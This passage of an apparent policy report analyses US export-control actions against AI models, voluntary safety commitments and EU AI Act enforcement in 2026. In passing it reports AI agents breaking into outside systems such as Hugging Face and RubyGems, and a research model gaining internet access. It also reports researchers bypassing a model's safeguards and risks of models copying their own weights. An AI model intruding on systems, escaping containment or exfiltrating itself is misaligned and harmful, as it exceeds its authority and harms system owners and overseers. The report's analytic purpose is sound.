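Governments can also use a power that legislators wrote for another purpose, which can be very fast. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

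Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, by which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Nobody had seen one that covered every foreigner in the world. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg.

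The letter's legal basis was shaky. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies two new claims in it. The first is that an AI model is itself controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule, which the administration had declined to enforce, covered only model weights. The second is that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. But the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is generally not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

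The evidence is also in dispute. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an incentive to minimise the problem, reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could reproduce that exploit, including several of its own older ones and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that officials had assessed the risk themselves (S&P Global, 2026). But the administration did not publish that assessment, and Anthropic says government testers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

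On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer suing over the order, points out that he set no criteria for doing so.

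The administration dealt with OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. Officials approved customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, but it was unclear how they chose them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the default. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, after talks with officials that its chief executive called a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI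 made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

### The voluntary framework

Just before this, the administration had chosen a different policy on paper. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack computers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to select. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

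The framework is narrower than the state laws because it covers only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that it could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August, and staff from the leading companies attended a briefing at the White House. Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that officials did not plan to publish the framework and that it would exclude open models.

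### Is this licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He complains that the public still can't tell which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, his longer August piece for the Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created a licence, but that the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to a two-week wait after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent does not prove much.

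The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Kessler's House testimony gave further support to both. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

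The administration's power is still closer to a veto that it may or may not use than to licensing. Anthropic needed no permit on 9 June, and a developer that ignores the framework today breaks no rule. For a large American company with a model that is good at hacking, the difference may be small in practice, but it is considerable in law. It is mostly to the company's disadvantage, because a licence applicant normally knows what to submit and can challenge a refusal.

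It is hard to find any such standard in the June episode. Lutnick's legal ground, an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, could apply to almost any capable model. Anthropic argued that if a single narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria he had used, whether he had tested rival models in the same way, and what would persuade him to lift the controls. The August framework has a threshold, but it is classified. There is a decent argument for some of this secrecy, since a detailed cyber test could show attackers what to aim for, but that doesn't explain why the administration withheld the procedure as well.

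Appeals were not much use either. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control statute from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger must make a narrower case, for example that the department exceeded its statutory powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, tried this on 23 June. It dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. OpenAI had nothing to appeal because it had received only a request. The executive order gives companies no enforceable rights.

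Even the letters became public mainly through leaks and the recipients' statements, which makes it hard to rule out bad motives. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Conner accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that a different administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a statutory power to block unsafe models, but objected to how the department had acted.

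Export controls took a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, which no lawsuit could have done. But export controls govern who receives a technology, and the framework covers models that a developer is preparing to share. Neither sets rules for the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which became public a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with the government's approval.

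## Why not rely on developers' own promises?

The usual argument against relying on developers to take enough care voluntarily is that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it is more careful than its rivals. This pressure could outweigh the strong reasons that the heads of AI companies have to prevent accidents. OpenAI, for example, had reason to avoid breaking into Hugging Face during the July tests, even though no law specified how securely it had to contain its models.

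### The competition argument

Suppose two companies, A and B, each earn $10 billion a year and must decide whether to spend $2 billion of it on safety. If only one company cuts this spending, it releases its models sooner and takes $4 billion of business from the other. Each company that cuts also makes an industry-wide disaster more likely, which costs A and B an expected $3 billion each. The table shows what each company would earn, in billions of dollars.

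| Choices | No rule | $5 billion penalty for cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 8 |
| A cuts, B spends | A 11, B 1 | A 6, B 1 |
| A spends, B cuts | A 1, B 11 | A 1, B 6 |
| Both cut | A 4, B 4 | A −1, B −1 |

Without a rule, company A earns more by cutting safety spending, whatever company B does. If B spends, A gets $11 billion by cutting and $8 billion by spending. If B cuts, A gets $4 billion by cutting and $1 billion by spending. B faces the same choice, so both cut and earn $4 billion each, although each would earn $8 billion if both spent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each company still gains $3 billion by breaking its promise.

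A law that imposed a $5 billion penalty for every violation would make spending the better choice in every case. Both companies would then earn $8 billion, and neither would pay the penalty. Enforcement has to be credible, though. If the regulator caught only one violation in five, the penalty would have to exceed $15 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not change either company's choice in this example, although a real company would also worry about bad publicity.

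The numbers include only the companies' own losses. A catastrophe could cost the public far more than a developer is worth, so even the level of care both companies would prefer might be too low for everyone else.

The argument fails if being careful is good for business. If cutting safety drove away customers and staff worth more than $3 billion, neither company would cut it. This is most plausible for precautions that protect the customer, such as keeping data private. A customer has less reason to pay for precautions against an attack on strangers, and usually can't tell whether the developer has taken them.

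Restraint can also be profitable if the companies face the same choice every year. Suppose each company spends on safety until the other cuts its spending, then cuts its own for good. The first to cut gains $3 billion that year but loses $4 billion in every later year. Continuing to spend is the better choice for any company that values a dollar next year at more than about 43 cents today, as almost all do. But this works only if each company quickly notices when the other cuts, which is difficult when the work is done in private, and harder with more companies, some of them in other countries. Retaliation also won't deter a company that expects to win the race outright, for instance by being the first to automate AI research.

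### The "Race to the Top"

The best-known case for voluntary action is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). It describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a precaution is practical and market pressure leads others to copy it. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and any developer can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

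Amodei claims that a company which cuts safety loses more than the table assumes. This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the main evidence is an executive's recollection, which vindicates that executive's own strategy. Amodei also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He admits too that a company does most to raise its rivals' safety standards when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

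Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a practice that spread in this way. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by March 2025. An earlier edition listed only three, and METR wrote it after governments had asked companies for such documents at a summit in Seoul. Most of the growth therefore followed the governments' request, so example alone can't explain it.

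### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do.

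Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for the answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Scores were worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

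A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret, and apart from their commitment to report publicly, they never promised to publish proof. Some of the 16 companies also develop few models of their own. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body that includes the largest developers, all scored at least 60%. Nobody had set up a way to check whether companies kept their commitments, which is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues point out that even a high score can't show whether the commitments changed what a company did.

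Companies went further in the commitments that governments launched at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies signed. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. This is close to a promise to stop, although each company chose its own thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, a promise that outsiders can easily check. Eight of the twenty had not published one by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

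*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the frameworks that did appear against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Yet the typical framework also fell well short of what rival companies had already agreed to do. A framework that combined the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median.

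Much of the trouble was vague wording. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development, and often left it unclear who could make them. Outsiders can hardly tell when a company breaks such a commitment. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents contained, and companies may do more or less than they write down. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) noted that it was often unclear whether companies followed their frameworks at all.

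### How companies revised their frameworks

A company can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that it announced the change and kept its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry.

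Other changes were mixed or made the promises stricter. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution against biological misuse. About a week before the release, it had narrowed the security standard for those protections so that they no longer had to stop certain sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Google DeepMind tightened its framework that September by adding the risks of harmful manipulation and of a model resisting shutdown.

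Anthropic made the most important retreat in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promised to do this regardless of what other developers did. It reasoned that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher considers the most revealing account of the change to be that of Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. She thinks competition leads companies to weaken such promises, even if the people involved are not negligent.

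That illustrates the competition argument, and it happened at the company that had done most to promote voluntary restraint. Anthropic did add regular public risk reports in the same revision, and two months later it withheld Mythos from general release. A company can evidently act more strictly than its written policy requires, but outsiders can't hold it to that stricter standard.

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's regular scorecard, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Its first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse part of version 3.0. The timing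 suggests that the approaching laws prompted some of the improvements, though the companies were also responding to more capable models.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a new set of promises on AI, which the administration now officially calls "super intelligence". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the executives as Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, are not on the list.

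The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

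The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The clause on hacking reflects recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In some ways the accord is firmer than the 2023 commitments, since a company either has an outside auditor and a board committee or it does not. But the accord asks the auditor to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), and the company decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former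 chair of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord doesn't assign any public authority to receive reports or empower one to impose sanctions. If a company broke its word, a state might still sue it for misleading the public, which is one of California's arguments against OpenAI, but the state would have to sue under other law.

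The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these measures into law over time, but disagreed almost immediately about how much remained to be done. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

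### OpenAI's pause

Before Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. No statute required the pause, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to agree to one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

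This is evidence against the crudest version of the competition argument, in which no company ever gives up an advantage, but it is weaker evidence that companies would restrain themselves for long. Giving up eleven days is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the months that a serious safety problem might take to solve. Senators were also debating a legal duty of care that September, so carrying on as normal would have been politically risky.

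OpenAI kept launching products during the pause, including a personal assistant at its developer conference on 29 September. Basu recounts that during Altman's speech there, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong, despite earlier warnings from its own staff.

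### Why OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules

By then OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking Congress for binding rules. OpenAI had supported licensing in 2023 but opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. On 9 September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, including testing models before deployment. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company had also pushed to toughen a California law it originally opposed. Anthropic had moved from supporting disclosure rules to supporting mandatory testing, and in November Amodei outlined a law that would also control the pace of development.

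The payoff table suggests a respectable reason for these requests. A company that wants to spend more on safety but fears losing ground benefits from a rule that makes its rivals spend more too. Amodei's reasoning is similar. He thinks AI is now advancing so fast that the industry must slow down, though he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, and he wants governments to help set the pace. Developers also have commercial reasons. A national law could spare them from following different rules in each state, and a developer that already employs large safety teams could meet many of the requirements cheaply.

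Critics suspect that AI companies want rules that suit them. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf is especially doubtful about Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. Without government backing, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

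Karpf's criticism is a reason to keep companies from designing their own regulation, but it also strengthens the case for regulating them. Similarly, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation holds that letting companies define safety for themselves amounts to having no standards, and it wants the government itself to examine developers.

A sincere company and a calculating one would both ask for common rules, so a company's public statements are a poor guide to its motives. A better test is whether it supports measures that would cost it more than its competitors. OpenAI backed four California bills in September, including ones on independent evaluation and standards for auditors, and Governor Newsom signed two of the four. Backing specific bills goes beyond a general call for regulation, but a company of OpenAI's size can absorb the cost of an evaluation much more easily than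 a smaller rival could.

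## What does European Union law require of model developers?

The European Union already has binding rules of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which negotiators added in December 2023, has applied since 2 August 2025 to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission could not enforce the chapter for the first year. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The 2026 amendments described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not the chapter on general-purpose models.

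### The model chapter, article by article

Article 51 defines which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance because a large number of businesses use it.

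Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument.

Article 53 applies to developers of all general-purpose models, including those too small to pose systemic risk. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with a similar exception for open models.

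The safety rules proper are in Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. It imposes four further duties:

- The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
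- It must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or what level of risk is too high. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice.

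### What the code of practice adds

Independent experts wrote the code with contributions from about 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework that sorts each risk into tiers. It must define the tiers in measurable terms, usually by what a model can do, and explain which tiers it considers acceptable and why. For each model, it must then work out how harm could occur, test for the relevant abilities, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must always consider four of the risks above (all except fundamental rights) and look for others that the model might pose. If the risk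 is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company may not continue developing, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk.

The chapter also requires developers to have most new models tested by independent evaluators. Its security rules cover theft by outsiders and by staff, and they treat the model itself as a possible insider threat because it might copy its own weights outside the developer's systems.

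This is a clear improvement on the voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, because wording such as "may consider" does not count as a measurable tier. But each company still sets its own thresholds, so two signatories could get identical results from identical models, and one could release its model while the other withheld its own, with both following the code. The AI Office, which receives the unredacted documents, could object that the more permissive company had failed in its duty under Article 55. Nobody knows yet how readily it would object, or whether a court would agree.

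The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, had some two dozen names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. None of the leading Chinese developers was on it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

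A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55, and must show the Commission that it does so by "alternative adequate means". In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the code's, one by one, and explain the differences. It also warns that non-signatories may face more questions and more requests for access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, infers from the office's first formal requests that it assumes a company has either signed the code or found another way to comply with the code's three chapters. The code is therefore voluntary in a rather narrow sense. Signing doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give, but the Commission may take a company's commitments under the code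 into account when it sets a fine.

### One model from training plan to incident

Suppose a Californian developer that has signed the code is planning Heron, its first model above the threshold. Training will use 20,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they will perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, or 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Training will pass 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks and end after 58 days at 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

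The developer can't wait until the total passes the threshold to notify the Commission. As soon as it settles the plan, it knows that Heron will pass the threshold, and the Commission's guidelines say that companies are expected to estimate their compute before a large training run begins. If the developer settles the plan on 1 March 2027, the deadlines are as follows.

| Date | Event | What the developer must do |
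|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | It settles the training plan | Notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 March |
| 15 March | It notifies the Commission | Finish a safety framework within four weeks, by 12 April, and send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| April to August | It trains and refines Heron | Run lighter tests at points fixed in advance, then a full risk assessment before release |
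| 1 September | It releases Heron | Give the AI Office a model report setting out the assessment and safeguards; if it files an interim version, the full one may follow within 15 business days, by 22 September |
| 4 November | It learns that criminals used Heron to wreck a water company's control systems | File a first incident report within two days, by 6 November |
| 4 December | The incident is still unresolved | File an update, and another at least every four weeks |
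| 20 December | It resolves the incident | File a final report within 60 days, by 18 February 2028 |
| 1 March 2028 | Heron is still among its most capable models | Update the model report, normally at least every six months |

The Act sets only the first of these deadlines. The code sets the rest, and a developer that has not signed it would have to justify its own timetable.

No official has to approve Heron before 1 September, and the AI Office may receive the model report on the day the public gets the model. In the terms used earlier for the biological-weapons test, EU law imposes a mandatory test with a duty to act on the result, not a licence.

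The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the kind of harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious injury or serious damage to property or the environment. The Commission has published a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

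It is less clear what counts as serious. The Act's definition covers disruption to infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper criticises many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined. If the water company had its pumps running again by the evening, Heron's developer could argue that the definition did not apply. If agents had only got into the company's network and looked around, the developer would have a stronger case under the Act, but the intrusion might still fall under the code's category of cybersecurity breaches. The definition also refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, a finished product such as a chatbot, although Article 55 places the duty on the developer of the underlying *model*.

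### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, matches the Office's main powers to four articles of the Act.

Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can repeat the demand and then impose a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. Incorrect or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

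Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can require access to the model through the interface customers use or through further technical means, including source code. It may conduct an evaluation if it cannot tell from the documents whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the office.

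Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores these measures, although the article calls them "requests". It can require risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding. Binding commitments could be much quicker than a contested order.

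Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million. A developer can contest a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which has full power to cancel or change it.

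Under amendments that took effect on 27 July, the office alone oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. OpenAI, for example, answers to one regulator for both its model and its chatbot, with some exceptions.

### The first four months

The office's only known enforcement so far has been to ask companies for information. In its first formal requests, sent on 24 August, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She would not name the companies. More than 30 AI companies received separate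 questions about copyright and training data. Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti* combined the two sets of questions, which made the safety inquiry look broader than it was.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both companies. But her summary of the questions, quoted in Bot Mutiny, covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the same subjects as the August requests, so the two disclosures may well concern the same letters.

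OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report about an episode in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers disclosed the episode in September and said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

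Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, treats a report on the RubyGems incident as required by the Act. The Commission had confirmed only that it received no formal report, and Euractiv more cautiously notes that the law's threshold for reporting is unclear. If the researchers are wrong about the attempted exploit, it is hard to find serious harm in the incident. But a company that reports only its worst incident decides for itself what the regulator learns, and the AI Office had warned developers earlier that month to take reporting seriously.

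Critics think the office is too slow and too small. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". That seems to conflict with OpenAI's notification, unless the blog post came first. Benifei believes the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise. Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the August requests as a necessary first step but said that requests alone would not enforce the Act. His newsletter was still reporting complaints about pace and resources in October (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and in late November it reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

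Critics readily cite the size of the AI Office's model evaluation unit, which has 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office as a whole is several times larger, but the evaluation unit matters more than its size suggests because the Commission can't require a developer to reduce a risk until somebody has evaluated the model. With outside help, 36 people could perhaps examine one or two frontier models thoroughly, but they could not investigate everything that goes wrong. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank, counted more than 300 incidents of AI "out of control" in July alone, according to Radiocor, although most were presumably far less serious than the Hugging Face break-in.

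The Commission has responded more directly to criticism that it is slow than to criticism of its staffing. At a briefing on 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Act was "fully enforced". He also said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for Brussels to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. At another briefing days later, the Commission said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. On expertise, it points to the Scientific Panel and to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom the AI Office appointed as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies'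 models.

Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the Act more or less directs the office to begin with documents. A cautious start would also make any later fine easier to defend in court. The complaint about capacity still stands, however. Advisers can help design an evaluation and judge its results, but someone still has to run it, probably for weeks, and the developer employs hundreds of people who know the model better.

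### Models that stay inside the company

One of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, and the most disputed question about the Act is whether it covers unreleased models.

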